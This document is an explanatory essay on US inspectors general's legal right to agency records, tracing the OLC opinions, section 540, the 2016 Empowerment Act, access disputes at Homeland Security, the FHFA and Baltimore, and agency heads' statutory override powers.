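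The exception could not be read literally, because it would then have covered only limits that appeared in section 6(a) or mentioned it. The Attorney General's override power over sensitive audits was in section 8E, which did not mention section 6(a), so a literal reading would have abolished that power without explanation. Even the inspector general did not argue for that.

Each side therefore proposed a looser reading. The inspector general took an "express limitation" to mean a law that specifically deals with disclosure to inspectors general. Section 8E would qualify, but the three secrecy laws would not, so section 6(a) would override them. The OLC took the phrase to mean any law that explicitly forbids disclosure and, properly interpreted, prevails over section 6(a). On that reading, the secrecy laws qualified too.

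The OLC admitted that both readings were plausible. It chose its own because an ambiguous text cannot be a clear statement, and because courts presume very strongly that a spending law does not change other laws. That presumption lets members of Congress vote on a budget without checking whether it repeals something. On this view, Section 218 still required the department to respond in a "timely" way and exposed officials to penalties for misusing public money, but it did not open any new records.

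### The inspectors general reply

On 3 August 2015, two weeks after the opinion, CIGIE wrote to the leaders of the two congressional oversight committees on behalf of 72 inspectors general. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, signed as CIGIE's chair. The letter called the language of section 6(a) "unequivocal" and warned that other agencies would copy the Justice Department.

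The best legal argument in the inspector general's submissions to the OLC compared two parts of the same section. When inspectors general ask a different agency for help, that agency's duty to provide it is subject to any "existing statutory restriction". The provision giving them access to their own agency's records did not include those words. The inspector general argued that Congress evidently knew how to make access subject to other laws and had chosen not to do so here.

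The OLC called this argument plausible and said it might win in another context. But an inference from silence was not a clear statement, and the silence could be explained another way. The duty on other agencies was also subject to practicality and to their own regulations. Having listed those limits, Congress may have added statutes so that no one would think they did not apply.

The inspector general also argued that the Attorney General could lawfully withhold sensitive material only under section 8E, which required her to give written reasons that went to Congress. The OLC replied that section 8E and the secrecy laws cover different things. Section 8E protects an informant's name even where no statute does, and it may not cover wiretap recordings from a closed case. That is correct, but it does not explain why Congress would require written notice for one kind of withholding but not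 for another.

Supporters in Congress made a simpler argument. Senator Claire McCaskill, a former state auditor, told the Senate in December 2015 that for 37 years "'all' meant all", according to the Congressional Record. She recalled telling her own auditors that a document an agency withholds probably contains something worth seeing. John Glenn, a retired senator who had helped write the 1978 Act, described "unrestricted access to agency records" as one of its founding principles. Paul Light, the historian of the inspectors general, called the restrictions the most aggressive assault on the idea of an inspector general since the beginning.

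### Who had the better reading

On the 1978 text, the OLC had the slightly better argument. "All" describes how many records the right covers. It does not tell an official what to do when another law forbids him to hand one over, and the Senate report answered that question in the OLC's favour. The inspector general argued that the report's phrase "subject to" limited only how inspectors general used information they already had, but the sentence is about access. CIGIE's letters do not address the passage, and Glenn's memory of the Act's principles, 37 years later, is weaker evidence than the committee's own report.

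The question is closer than the OLC suggested, for two reasons. First, the OLC relied on two Supreme Court rulings on grand jury secrecy, both from 1983, so the drafters of the 1978 Act could not have known how explicit the Court would expect them to be. Second, the same Senate report said the Privacy Act would cause no difficulty, because "all information within the agency would be available" to the inspector general under that law's exception for sharing inside an agency. The committee expected other laws to apply, but it does not seem to have expected them to keep much of an agency's information from its own inspector general.

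The inspector general had the better reading of section 218. He had complained to a Senate appropriations subcommittee about being denied direct access to exactly these three kinds of material, and months later Congress banned spending on such denials. Under the OLC's interpretation, the department could keep withholding everything it could legally withhold before. There is a presumption against changing laws through the budget, but here it produced a result that Congress can hardly have wanted.

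CIGIE's strongest objection was that the department could decide what its own inspector general may see, because every exception the OLC found in the secrecy laws depends on a judgement by someone in the department. CIGIE wrote that this turned the principle of independent oversight "on its head". The OLC did not really answer the objection, because it considered how much access the inspector general ought to have a policy question.

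### Refusals at other agencies

The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, also withheld records from its inspector general, Kathy Buller, who was investigating how the agency handled reports of sexual assault against volunteers. Congress had ordered a review after a volunteer was murdered in Benin in 2009, and several dozen volunteers had said that the agency ignored or mishandled their complaints. The agency's lawyers refused to release the reports, citing privacy restrictions. They later agreed to release some material, but Buller said it was heavily redacted. The Peace Corps said it had cooperated fully.

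CIGIE names the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, as another agency that restricted its inspector general's access to records. According to the letter, the Board and the Peace Corps withheld records by claiming common-law privilege or arguing that other laws prohibited access. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, is a familiar example of a common-law privilege. The letter does not specify which argument each agency used or how the Board's dispute ended.

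Both agencies acted before the 2015 opinion, so they cannot have relied on it. Its reasoning would not have helped a claim of privilege much anyway. The OLC concluded that "all records" did not override detailed statutes in which Congress had protected the privacy of outsiders such as grand jury witnesses and bank customers. The common-law privileges were created by judges rather than Congress, and agencies usually use them to protect their own information.

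The refusal with the clearest result was at the Commerce Department, where the inspector general had to abandon an audit of how the department enforced trade agreements. The department's lawyers had refused to hand over companies' business records because they thought doing so might break another federal law, and they said their view rested on guidance from the OLC.

In late 2015, the administration offered to restore full access only for the Justice Department's inspector general. Senator Charles Grassley called this "no fix at all", since the other 71 inspectors general would still depend on their agencies' lawyers.

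### Section 540 names the only exception

In its August letter, CIGIE asked Congress to provide that no law restricting access would apply to inspectors general unless that law expressly said so. On 15 December 2015, McCaskill and Johnson asked the Senate to pass, without a formal vote, a bill containing such a rule. The bill did not become law that month, but section 540 of a spending law enacted on 18 December included the rule.

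Section 540 barred agencies from using that year's money to deny inspectors general access "under any provision of law", except one that "expressly refers to the Inspector General and expressly limits" the inspector general's access. The rider covered every inspector general funded by the same spending law, which paid for the Justice Department and several other agencies. It also required inspectors general to obey any legal limits on passing the information on, which addresses most of the privacy concern behind the 2015 opinion.

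The Deputy Attorney General asked the OLC what this meant, and the answer came on 27 April 2016. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016), the same official who had signed the 2015 opinion concluded that the department "may (and must)" disregard all three secrecy laws when its inspector general asked for material. The OLC used the same demanding test as before and gave three reasons why section 540 passed it:

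- The text had only one plausible meaning. The secrecy laws are provisions of law, and none of them limits an inspector general by name.
- The words "under any provision of law" dealt directly with conflicts between laws. Congress could not have overridden the secrecy laws by accident.
- Congress had written one exception, which implied that it wanted no others. The exception would have had almost no purpose if agencies could still rely on ordinary secrecy laws.

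The exception also fixed the problem that had made section 218 ineffective. Section 8E mentions the inspector general and lets the Attorney General block an audit, so it easily fitted the exception. The OLC no longer had to stretch the text to preserve the Attorney General's power, and without that stretched reading, the secrecy laws could no longer limit the inspector general's access.

Because section 540 was a spending condition, the OLC also had to show that a refusal costs money. It reasoned that withholding a file takes paid staff time and probably uses electricity, paper or a computer. An employee whose salary came from an earlier year's budget might not be covered by the rule, but the inspector general could then take the request to that employee's superior.

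The budget rule lasted only until the fiscal year ended on 30 September 2016, however, five months after the opinion. The OLC did not consider what the department or the inspector general would have to do with material already handed over once the rule expired.

### The permanent rule and its grand jury procedure

The House passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act on 8 December 2016 and the Senate passed it the next day. It became law on 16 December. The Act no longer included the power to compel testimony from contractors and former employees, which Johnson had promoted a year earlier.

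The 2016 access rule kept the two parts of section 540 and made them permanent for every inspector general under the Act. It replaced the ban on spending with a notwithstanding clause, so nobody has to prove any longer that a refusal spends public money. Congress also narrowed the exception slightly. Section 540 had made an exception for any "provision of law" that named the inspector general and limited their access, but the new text requires a provision "enacted by Congress", so an agency cannot create an exception by regulation.

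This probably settles the privilege argument as well, because Congress did not enact the common-law privileges, so they cannot meet the exception. A lawyer could still argue that a privilege is not a "provision of law" and that the notwithstanding clause therefore does not reach it. But the lawyer would then need another reason why "all records" excludes a privileged memo, and there is none in the text.

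The Act also introduced a procedure that lets the Attorney General refuse, on listed grounds, to give grand jury evidence to inspectors general outside the Justice Department. For them, the permanent law is weaker than section 540, which had no separate rule for grand jury evidence. If the Attorney General refuses a request, the inspector general may respond by sending comments to committees of Congress.

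If the U.S. Congress had not exempted the Justice Department's inspector general, the Attorney General would again have decided what her own inspector general could see. That inspector general instead relies on the general rule, which overrides Rule 6(e), the grand jury secrecy rule, as it does any other secrecy law, because the OLC treats Rule 6(e) as a statute.

The 2016 Act was also a compromise with management. It lets several department heads use their override powers to keep information from an inspector general. The older text mentioned using those powers only to stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena.

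### What a drafter can take from the four wordings

Section 540 held up when agencies refused access, but the 1978 clause and section 218 did not. The 2016 clause was untested when it passed, though agencies have refused access under it since 2025. Its best support at the start was the OLC's reading of section 540, a ruling by executive branch lawyers on a rider that was due to expire in five months. No court had considered any of the four wordings in this dispute.

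The word "all" failed because the dispute was about which law an official should obey. The FBI's lawyers agreed that a wiretap transcript was a record, but they questioned whether the access law or the secrecy law applied to it. Even the longest possible list of documents would not have resolved that. The conflict was resolved by a sentence that stated in advance which law prevailed.

A notwithstanding clause might not have been enough by itself. The Office of Legal Counsel warned in 2015 that even "notwithstanding any other provision of law" might not always override a detailed secrecy scheme, and it cited a federal appeals court that had read such clauses in context. The express-mention exception makes the clause much harder to interpret narrowly, because it specifies what a valid limit must look like. It also requires anyone who wants secrecy to persuade Congress to name the inspector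 general in a public law.

The failure of section 218 suggests that a drafter should list the exceptions that everyone expects to survive. Section 218 was too strict to be credible because it left no room for a power of the Attorney General that both sides accepted. The OLC had to read the text more loosely to make room for that power, and the looser reading also allowed the secrecy laws to limit access.

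A conflict rule helps only when a manager cites another law to justify withholding records. According to the department, the drug agency's 11-month delay over the Honduras records was not based on the disputed laws. For that kind of refusal, the 2016 text adds only the word "timely" and a duty to report the delay to Congress.

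## Has the stronger American wording held up since 2025?

The 2016 wording left agency lawyers almost no room to argue that another law forbids them to hand over a record. In the best-documented dispute since then, at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), management does not seem to have tried that argument. Management instead disputed what "access" means in practice, such as whether an inspector general may log in to a database and whether he must first explain why. At the federal housing finance regulator, the watchdog complained about withheld records a month after the agency's director cut most of its budget.

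Neither of these inspectors general can take the agency to court, but Baltimore's inspector general can, under a city charter whose wording is in some ways weaker.

### Eleven refusals at Homeland Security

On 2 March 2026, Joseph Cuffari, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. His letter, *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2026), lists 11 denials or delays, which fall into four groups.

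| What the department refused | System or programme | Date of request | Work affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login the office already had | Enforcement Integrated Database (immigration enforcement) | About 2015 | Many audits and inspections |
| | Integrated Security Management System (people eligible to see secrets) | May 2025 | Two criminal investigations |
| Direct access to a live system | BorderStat (border crossings) | 10 January 2025 | An audit |
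| | TECS (border screening) | 23 May 2025 | An audit |
| | Secure Flight (checks of air passengers against watchlists) | 18 July 2025 | An audit |
| | Unified Immigration Portal (arrests, detentions and releases) | 11 August 2025 | Risk assessments |
| | Integrated Decision Support (an immigration enforcement system) | 24 September 2025 | An audit |
| Access to a counterintelligence database, known as CI2MS | CI2MS | 3 April 2025 | A criminal investigation |
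| | CI2MS | 16 September 2025 | An audit |
| A clearance formality | One intelligence agency's restricted programme | 5 September 2025 | A review of the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life |
| | Another intelligence agency's restricted programme | 24 October 2025 | A criminal investigation |

The 11 items on the list cover eight numbered projects and some general work, and one criminal investigation appears three times. *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026), an article from The Hill reposted by QOSHE, counts them as 11 separate investigations. The criminal investigation has national security implications, and another federal law enforcement agency had asked Cuffari's office to join it in early 2025.

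The office had used the Enforcement Integrated Database for about ten years, both to carry out audits and to decide what to audit next. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which runs the database, ended that access on 19 November 2025 at the request of Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Seven weeks earlier, the department had ended investigators' standing access to the database of people eligible to see classified information. Investigators now have to request those files case by case, and someone in the department may learn from each request who is under suspicion. The inspectors general raised the same objection in 2011, when they believed the FBI was screening files before releasing them.

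With the five live systems, the main problem was that auditors could not check the data they received. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gave auditors extracts from Secure Flight that they could not validate. CBP offered "predefined extracts" from its immigration portal but no login. An auditor given an extract with 10,000 arrests, for example, cannot tell from the file whether the system holds 12,000.

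The department did offer access to CI2MS for the criminal investigation, but on conditions that would have required Cuffari to reveal details of the case to people with no need to know them, some of whom might have had a connection to the suspects. Anyone who learned those details could also become a witness, which would complicate a prosecution. According to Cuffari, the department promised in July 2025 to open the database once the Director of National Intelligence authorised it. He obtained the authorisation on 5 September and still did not get access.

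The clearance formality is a briefing called an "indoctrination". Some intelligence is so restricted that even people with a high clearance need separate approval and this briefing before they can read it. In both cases on the list, the agency that owned the intelligence had approved the request, but the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which gives the briefing, refused to give it. In the review prompted by the attempt on Trump's life, the office refused to brief Cuffari himself.

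### The demand for a scoping memo

Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, denied blocking anything. She told a House committee on 4 March that Cuffari could have access to anything in the department if he supplied a scoping memo, a document setting out what a review will cover. She said that he wanted "unfettered access to every single thing in the department" and that no other inspector general had demanded this.

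The department's general counsel, James Percival, had already answered Cuffari by letter on 30 January. According to Cuffari, the letter made access depend on further justification under a framework of "six distinct variables". Percival also wrote that Cuffari had asked for "continuous, unlimited, and real time access to all information systems", and raised the prospect of "fishing expeditions". Cuffari denied making such a request and added that rummaging through records without a clear purpose would be inefficient and an abuse of his authority.

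Part of the department's concern is reasonable. A person needs a specific reason to see classified information, and the department told The Hill that much of what is on its classified servers belongs to other intelligence agencies. A permanent login also exposes records about people under no suspicion.

The inspector general's auditors found that all of the more than 76,000 users on CBP's network could use a highly privileged account that let them change passwords and permissions, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. An agency with that problem has good reason to review every login, including the auditors'. But the account was dangerous because it could be used to alter the system, and auditors usually need only read access.

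But the request for a scoping memo does not explain most of the refusals. Cuffari wrote that his office already tells the relevant part of the department the subject, scope and objective of every audit, inspection and evaluation. A memo would therefore have given management new information mainly about criminal investigations, where disclosure does the most harm. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, told The Hill that in five years he had never considered giving his department a scoping memo for an investigation, and had never heard of another inspector general doing so.

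When The Hill asked about Noem's statement, the department gave a narrower rule, saying it requires a scoping memo when an inspector general wants access to classified databases. That rule could cover the counterintelligence database, but it does not obviously cover systems that record border crossings or immigration arrests. Other agencies' ownership of the intelligence is also a poor reason to refuse the two briefings, because those agencies had already agreed.

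Under Section 406, the access clause, the department's only possible ground for refusal was a law that names the inspector general and limits his access. According to Cuffari, Percival cited no such law. Noem also had a separate power to withhold sensitive material or end a project, with notice to Congress. She had not used it, but she had asked for a list of pending projects so that she could consider doing so.

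Cuffari therefore had a much stronger legal argument about the conditions. The clause requires a record to relate to the department's programmes and operations, not to a particular case, and it does not require the inspector general to explain a request. The memo would have given him a right closer to OLAF's, which covers only data relevant to an authorised investigation. Even a "fishing expedition" may be part of an auditor's job, because a risk assessment is meant to find problems that nobody has yet reported.

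### Words the Act does not contain

The argument about logins is more evenly balanced. Section 406 grants "timely access" to "all records" and "other materials", but it does not explicitly require that access be direct, standing or live. A manager can argue that handing over copies satisfies the right, since Congress gave inspectors general access to records without mentioning the systems that store them.

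Cuffari's best answer is that the contents of a database are materials "available to" the department, because its own staff can see them by logging in. An inspector general who has to wait for a manager to prepare a file has less access than the manager. The law's purpose also supports him, because an auditor who depends on management to select the records cannot independently check management's work.

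On the text alone, a complete and prompt copy would probably be enough. A predefined extract would not be if the inspector general has asked for everything, because "all records" does not let management choose which ones to provide. Supplying a full copy would often be worse for the department than granting a login. A full copy of TECS would put a second set of sensitive border records on another computer, and it would start going out of date the same day.

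The claim to standing access has less support in the Act's text. Ten years of practice shows the arrangement was workable, but it does not create a legal right. A department that answered every individual request promptly could say it had complied. The inspector general's strongest point is that individual requests reveal his targets, but the Act has no rule protecting the secrecy of a request.

The word "timely" should still have helped Cuffari's investigators get access to the counterintelligence database, but they had none when the letter went to Congress, eleven months after the first request. The word sets no deadline after which a delay counts as a refusal, so management could keep proposing terms without formally refusing access.

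The refused briefings are harder to fit into the clause. Cuffari was asking his own department to brief him so that he could read another agency's records. A lawyer could call that a request for "information or assistance", which falls under the Act's weaker duty to help where practicable. A briefing seems practicable, but the stronger right to records probably does not cover it.

### After Noem's dismissal

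Trump dismissed Noem within days of the letter, though CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* does not attribute the dismissal to this dispute. The dispute was still open on 25 March, when Welch and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, asked Cuffari how the department's lack of cooperation might be affecting any inquiry into advertising contracts that Noem had approved. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, was testifying on the department's budget by early June, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Secretary Mullin Testifies on FY27 DHS Budget* (2026).

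It is unclear whether Mullin restored the access. In April and July 2026, CBP gave Cuffari's office evidence that it had begun to fix the problems with its privileged accounts, and the auditors closed one recommendation as a result. Ordinary cooperation therefore continued on at least one audit. But the evidence concerned the security of CBP's own network and does not show that auditors got into BorderStat or TECS. The audit had also been running since October 2024, through most of the period in which CBP was refusing direct access to its databases.

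By the test used for the earlier wordings, the clause failed to secure live and standing access at Homeland Security through March 2026, when the record ends. A quiet settlement under Mullin would improve that result, but it would not show whether the department now read the clause differently or just had a new secretary. The notwithstanding clause and the express-mention exception worked as Congress intended, since the department apparently relied on no other secrecy statute, though they did not stop management from setting its own conditions.

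### The housing regulator's records and its watchdog's budget

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), led by Bill Pulte, supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the US mortgage market. On 30 October 2026, *Exclusive-Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says* (Taylor and Prentice, 2026) reported that the agency had refused to give records to its internal watchdog, obstructing reviews of the agency's oversight that Congress had ordered.

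The FHFA Office of Inspector General had made no such complaint six months earlier. Its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, lists "no instances to report" in the section on refusals of information and attempts to interfere with the office's independence. Either the refusals began after March, or the office had not treated earlier difficulties as refusals.

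The office has also had several heads in a short time, which makes the lack of reported refusals harder to interpret. The White House removed Joe Allen, the acting inspector general, in late 2025. This came soon after he tried to give key information to prosecutors in the case against Letitia James, New York's attorney general, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *Protective detail requested for housing official*. Pulte had urged the Justice Department to prosecute her. Allen's successor, Christian Schrank, arrived in December and signed the report that listed no refusals. By September 2026, James Hodge was running the office.

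An acting head who can easily lose the job has a reason to settle disputes quietly, so a report without refusals is weaker evidence of full access than it would be from a head whose job is secure. This does not show that Schrank left anything out.

A month before the Reuters story, Pulte had cut the watchdog's funding. The office had asked for $57.6 million for the 2027 fiscal year, and he gave it $20 million, according to Senate Banking Committee Democrats (2026), who called the cut unlawful. That was more than 60% below the previous year's operating budget. Hodge warned that he would have to cut up to 80% of the staff and that criminal investigations would effectively stop (Newhouse, 2026, *Housing finance agency chief moves to slash watchdog's budget*). He expected to lay off about 40 investigators.

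Pulte justified the cut by saying the office cost more, as a share of its agency's spending, than comparable inspectors general, according to Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026). That comparison is a weak guide to how much oversight the agency needs, because the agency's payroll is tiny beside the roughly $7.8 trillion in assets held by the two companies it supervises. The article also notes that the office was reportedly investigating Pulte's own alleged misconduct. But the case does not establish his motive, and the public complaint about records came after the cut.

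The FHFA's director can do this because the agency collects fees from the companies it regulates and transfers a share to the inspector general's office. The law requires the fees to cover the agency's reasonable costs, which the senators argue include the inspector general's. According to the office, the agency had always transferred the money on time until 2026.

No access clause could have prevented the cut. An evaluation ends when the evaluators lose their jobs, just as it does when the agency withholds a file, and a right to "all records" does not fund the staff to read them. Congress has at least recognised the danger by requiring the semiannual reports to describe budget constraints "designed to limit" an office's capabilities, but the funding still depends on the director.

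### An inspector general cannot sue

Cuffari used the remedies the Act gave him. He wrote to Noem, as the agency head, on 19 December 2025. Percival, whose department had set the conditions, replied six weeks later. Cuffari then went to Congress.

Even that step had an uncertain legal basis. One rule requires notice to Congress 30 days after a report to the agency head. If he counted the December letter as that report, his notice was due on 18 January. He wrote to Congress on 2 March and did not mention the rule. Instead he cited a reporting duty in a spending law, conceded that it had technically expired, and said he had an "inherent obligation" to tell Congress anyway.

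Percival had also warned the inspector general about going to Congress. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, quoted Percival as saying that a notice about access problems could amount to "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation". Peters called this a threat and opened an inquiry. The warning is serious because Congress is the inspector general's only outside remedy.

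A separate dispute concerned a classified report on covert tests of airport checkpoints. Cuffari's office finished it in late 2025, after TSA began to let passengers keep their shoes on, and sources told CBS News that it raised serious concerns about the change. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, confronted Noem over an allegation that her department had issued a memo to stop Cuffari from discussing the report with certain committees. Under such a restriction, an inspector general could have access to all the records and still be unable to discuss the findings with those committees.

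Congress can put pressure on an agency by holding hearings, subpoenaing officials and cutting its budget. But it does so only when enough members want to, and the party that controls the committees may not want to embarrass its own president. Grassley and another Republican senator, Thom Tillis, did press Noem in public, but their criticism does not appear to have reopened any databases at the time.

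A criminal case offers one other route to records. Cuffari cited a 1997 federal appeals court ruling, *In re Grand Jury Subpoena*, for the rule that a federal agency has no institutional privilege against a federal criminal investigation. The case arose when the White House resisted a grand jury subpoena from an independent counsel. But an inspector general has to persuade a prosecutor to seek such a subpoena, and most prosecutors answer to the Attorney General. Auditors who want border statistics cannot use this route.

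The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has a stronger remedy. Under title 31 of the U.S. Code, its head, the Comptroller General, can send an agency a written request for a withheld record, which the agency has 20 days to answer. If the agency does not produce the record, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the President, Congress and others. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General can sue in federal court through a lawyer of their own choice.

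If Cuffari had been able to use this procedure when he wrote to Noem on 19 December, and had filed his report as soon as the first 20 days ended, he could have sued on 28 January, two days before Percival replied. The department would then have had to defend the "six distinct variables" in court.

The GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which might rule out CI2MS. The President or the budget director can also block some suits by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. The GAO can sue only for records. Grassley said in March 2026 that it had been unable to get the checkpoint report or speak to TSA staff, and a lawsuit under title 31 could at most have produced the report.

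The right to sue is also less secure than it appears from the statute. In 2002, the Comptroller General sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of an energy task force. A federal judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General had not suffered the personal injury required for standing to sue, and the GAO did not appeal. Congress strengthened the statutory authority to sue in 2017, but standing is a constitutional requirement, so a statute cannot fully settle the objection.

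An inspector general who sued a secretary would face a bigger constitutional problem than the GAO, which belongs to the legislative branch. Both parties would be in the executive branch, so the government could argue that the President should settle the dispute. The Justice Department also normally represents federal agencies in court, so without a special provision for a lawyer, the inspector general might depend on the same department that represents the secretary.

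### Baltimore's inspector general can sue

Article X, section 4 of Baltimore's city charter lets the inspector general issue a subpoena to require testimony or "any information, document, report, record, account, or other material", and enforce it "in any court of competent jurisdiction". Voters approved these powers in 2018. The charter contains no promise of "all records" and no notwithstanding clause. Unlike the federal Act, it does not exempt the government that she oversees from her subpoenas.

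The present dispute began after Ebony Thompson became city solicitor in January 2024 and took over the law department. The department then announced that it would now treat every request from the inspector general as a request under the Maryland Public Information Act, which lets members of the public ask for government records, subject to exemptions. The city argued that the Act covers every request for information, even one from another part of the same government.

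In June 2025, Baltimore's inspector general, Isabel Mercedes Cumming, subpoenaed a mayoral office responsible for neighbourhood safety. According to CBS News' *Court denies Baltimore's request to seal records*, her office was investigating reports of fraudulent bills from contractors in a youth programme. The law department sent back heavily redacted documents, citing the public records law and attorney-client privilege. In January 2026, it revoked her office's access to the city's servers, which earlier law department officials had allowed.

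Some legal authority supported the city. In *Montgomery County v. Shropshire* (2011), a dispute over police files, Maryland's highest court considered a county inspector general's request under the public records law. In February 2026, Thompson pointed to new advice from the state attorney general's office about records protected by privilege and privacy rules (Baltimore City Department of Law's *Recent Opinion from the Maryland Attorney General* (2026)). Her position also has support from the general principle that a city charter cannot ordinarily override state law.

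Judge Pamela White rejected the city's main argument on 14 August 2026. Her *Decision and Order* (Circuit Court for Baltimore City, 2026) held that a subpoena is a legal order, so an inspector general who issues one is not an "applicant" under the state public records law. The Montgomery County inspector general had made only a request, and the county code allowed a subpoena only after a request had failed. White did not need a notwithstanding clause, because on her reading the charter and the public records law did not conflict. If she had found that the public records law applied, the charter would have been little help to Cumming.

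White refused to dismiss the case and ordered the city to respond promptly and in full to the listed subpoenas and to all those issued to city bodies since 10 April. Ten days later she denied the city's request to reconsider (Shen 2026, *Judge denies city's request for reconsideration in Baltimore inspector general lawsuit*). She has not yet ruled on Cumming's motion for final judgment and has asked the city to identify, under oath, any facts it disputes.

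Cumming could not have got this far with the city's lawyers. Thompson argued that the charter makes the solicitor the only legal representative of the whole city government, including the inspector general. But the law department was also redacting the documents and deciding whether anyone could go to court to get them. White found a conflict of interest and let Cumming keep the outside lawyers who were representing her for free, as CBS News' *Baltimore fraud watchdog can keep attorneys as she fights City Hall* reported in April. If only the solicitor could have filed the case, a right to enforce a subpoena would have been of little use to Cumming.

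The remedy has also been slow, with fourteen months between the June 2025 subpoenas and the August 2026 order. The subpoena clause has so far held up before one trial judge, but the city may still challenge that judge's interpretation on appeal.

Server access remains in doubt for much the same reason as at Homeland Security. The city says the charter never granted it, and the charter does not mention servers. White wrote that restricting access to city data appeared to interfere with the inspector general's duties, but her August order covers the subpoenas and does not restore the login. A bill by Councilman Mark Conway would make the inspector general a co-custodian of city records, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Empowering Baltimore’s IG Would Restore Trust to City Government*, an opinion piece supporting the change. She would then hold the records herself and would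 not have to ask the law department for them.

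## When may the head of an agency lawfully block its inspector general?

Kristi Noem could have lawfully refused Cuffari's requests by using the override power, which lets a few agency heads stop a project or withhold material for stated reasons. She did not use it, but her general counsel, James Percival, cited it to the inspector general's office as grounds for requesting a list of everything the office was working on.

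### The Homeland Security override, step by step

The power is in section 417 of title 5, the U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Homeland Security*. On most matters the secretary has only "general supervision" of the inspector general. But the inspector general comes under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" when an audit, investigation or subpoena requires access to sensitive information on any of six subjects:

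- intelligence, counterintelligence or counterterrorism;
- ongoing criminal investigations or proceedings;
- undercover operations;
- the identity of confidential sources;
- matters whose disclosure would, in the secretary's judgement, seriously threaten people or property under Secret Service protection;
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

At a department that runs the border police, the immigration police and the Secret Service, this list covers a lot of what an inspector general would want to examine. If a Border Patrol agent shoots someone, a criminal investigation may already be under way, and the list could then cover the shooting.

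The secretary must also determine that a prohibition is necessary to prevent the disclosure of information on the six subjects, to preserve national security, or to prevent "a significant impairment to the interests of the United States". The disclosure ground is loose because section 417 does not specify who the information must be kept from. If showing a file to the inspector general's staff counts as disclosure, every project that needs sensitive files meets the test. If only disclosure to outsiders counts, the secretary has to believe that the office would leak or publish the material. The narrower reading fits better with the rest of the Act, which already forbids inspectors general from publishing protected information. But section 417 leaves the determination to the secretary and provides for no review.

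Once a ground is established, the secretary may forbid the inspector general to carry out or complete the project, see the information, or issue the subpoena. In 2016 Congress added the option of blocking only the information. Under the older text, which was still in the U.S. Code (2013), an Attorney General who wanted to protect one file had to stop the whole audit. In every case, the head can act only after the inspector general has decided to go ahead.

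Within seven days of using the power, the secretary must notify the inspector general in writing and give reasons. Within 30 days of receiving the notice, the inspector general must send a copy to the Speaker of the House, the President of the Senate and the responsible committees, with a written response that states whether he agrees and, if not, why.

Congress may therefore hear of a prohibition up to 37 days after the secretary issues it. The prohibition has no expiry date, and Congress cannot lift it without passing a law. But section 417 preserves Congress's right to seek the information, so a committee can ask for a file that the secretary kept from the inspector general.

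### The other departments and the CIA

Congress used different texts for different agencies. The versions for the Justice, Treasury, Energy and Defense Departments are in the same title of the U.S. Code, with Defense's under *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has a separate statute in title 50.

| Who may block | Subjects | Grounds | Notice to the inspector general | Notice to Congress |
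|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Homeland Security | The six above | Prevent disclosure, preserve national security, or prevent significant impairment to US interests | Written reasons within 7 days | Inspector general sends the notice and a response within 30 days of receiving it |
| Attorney General | Civil and criminal investigations, undercover operations, sources, intelligence, national security | Prevent disclosure or significant impairment to national interests | Written reasons, no deadline | Inspector general sends the notice within 30 days of receiving it |
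| Treasury Secretary | Similar to Justice, plus policy deliberations that could move markets | Same as Justice | Written reasons, no deadline | Same as Justice |
| Defense Secretary | Operational plans, intelligence, some criminal investigations, national security | Preserve national security interests | No rule | Inspector general reports within 30 days; the secretary sends reasons within 30 days after that |
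| Energy Secretary | Nuclear secrets and intelligence (access only) | Protect national security or prevent significant impairment to national security interests | Written reasons within 7 days | Inspector general reports within 30 days of receiving the notice |
| CIA Director | Any | Protect "vital national security interests" | Told when Congress is told | Director sends reasons to the intelligence committees within 7 days |

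At Justice and Treasury, the agency head has no deadline for giving the inspector general written notice of a block. The inspector general's 30 days start only when that notice arrives, so an Attorney General could block an audit in January and put the reasons in writing in April without breaking any time limit. At Defense, Congress hears of the block from the inspector general and may wait another month for the secretary's reasons.

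The Treasury Secretary cannot use the override against the separate inspector general for tax administration. However, the same section limits that inspector general's access to tax returns to what the tax secrecy law allows, which is an example of the express-mention exception. The Justice Department's inspector general, by contrast, must refer to another office any allegations of misconduct by the department's lawyers that concern litigation, investigations or legal advice. Nobody has to notify Congress each time, because the law itself excludes these allegations from the inspector general's remit.

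Congress created the CIA's statutory inspector general in late 1989 and gave the Director the override power at the same time. Kaiser (1989), in *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General*, found that the only other agency heads with a similar power at that time were those of Defense, Justice and Treasury. Congress added a section for Homeland Security in 2003 and one for Energy in 2016. The U.S. Code (2021) gives the Director of National Intelligence the same power as the CIA Director over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a group, also with a "vital" interests test and a seven-day limit.

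The CIA text covers the broadest range of subjects but sets the strictest grounds for blocking. It is also the fastest at getting reports to Congress, because the Director reports directly rather than through the inspector general. But the inspector general gets a copy of the Director's reasons only to the extent consistent with protecting intelligence sources and methods. The inspector general may send comments to the committees, but these will be hard to write without having read the reasons.

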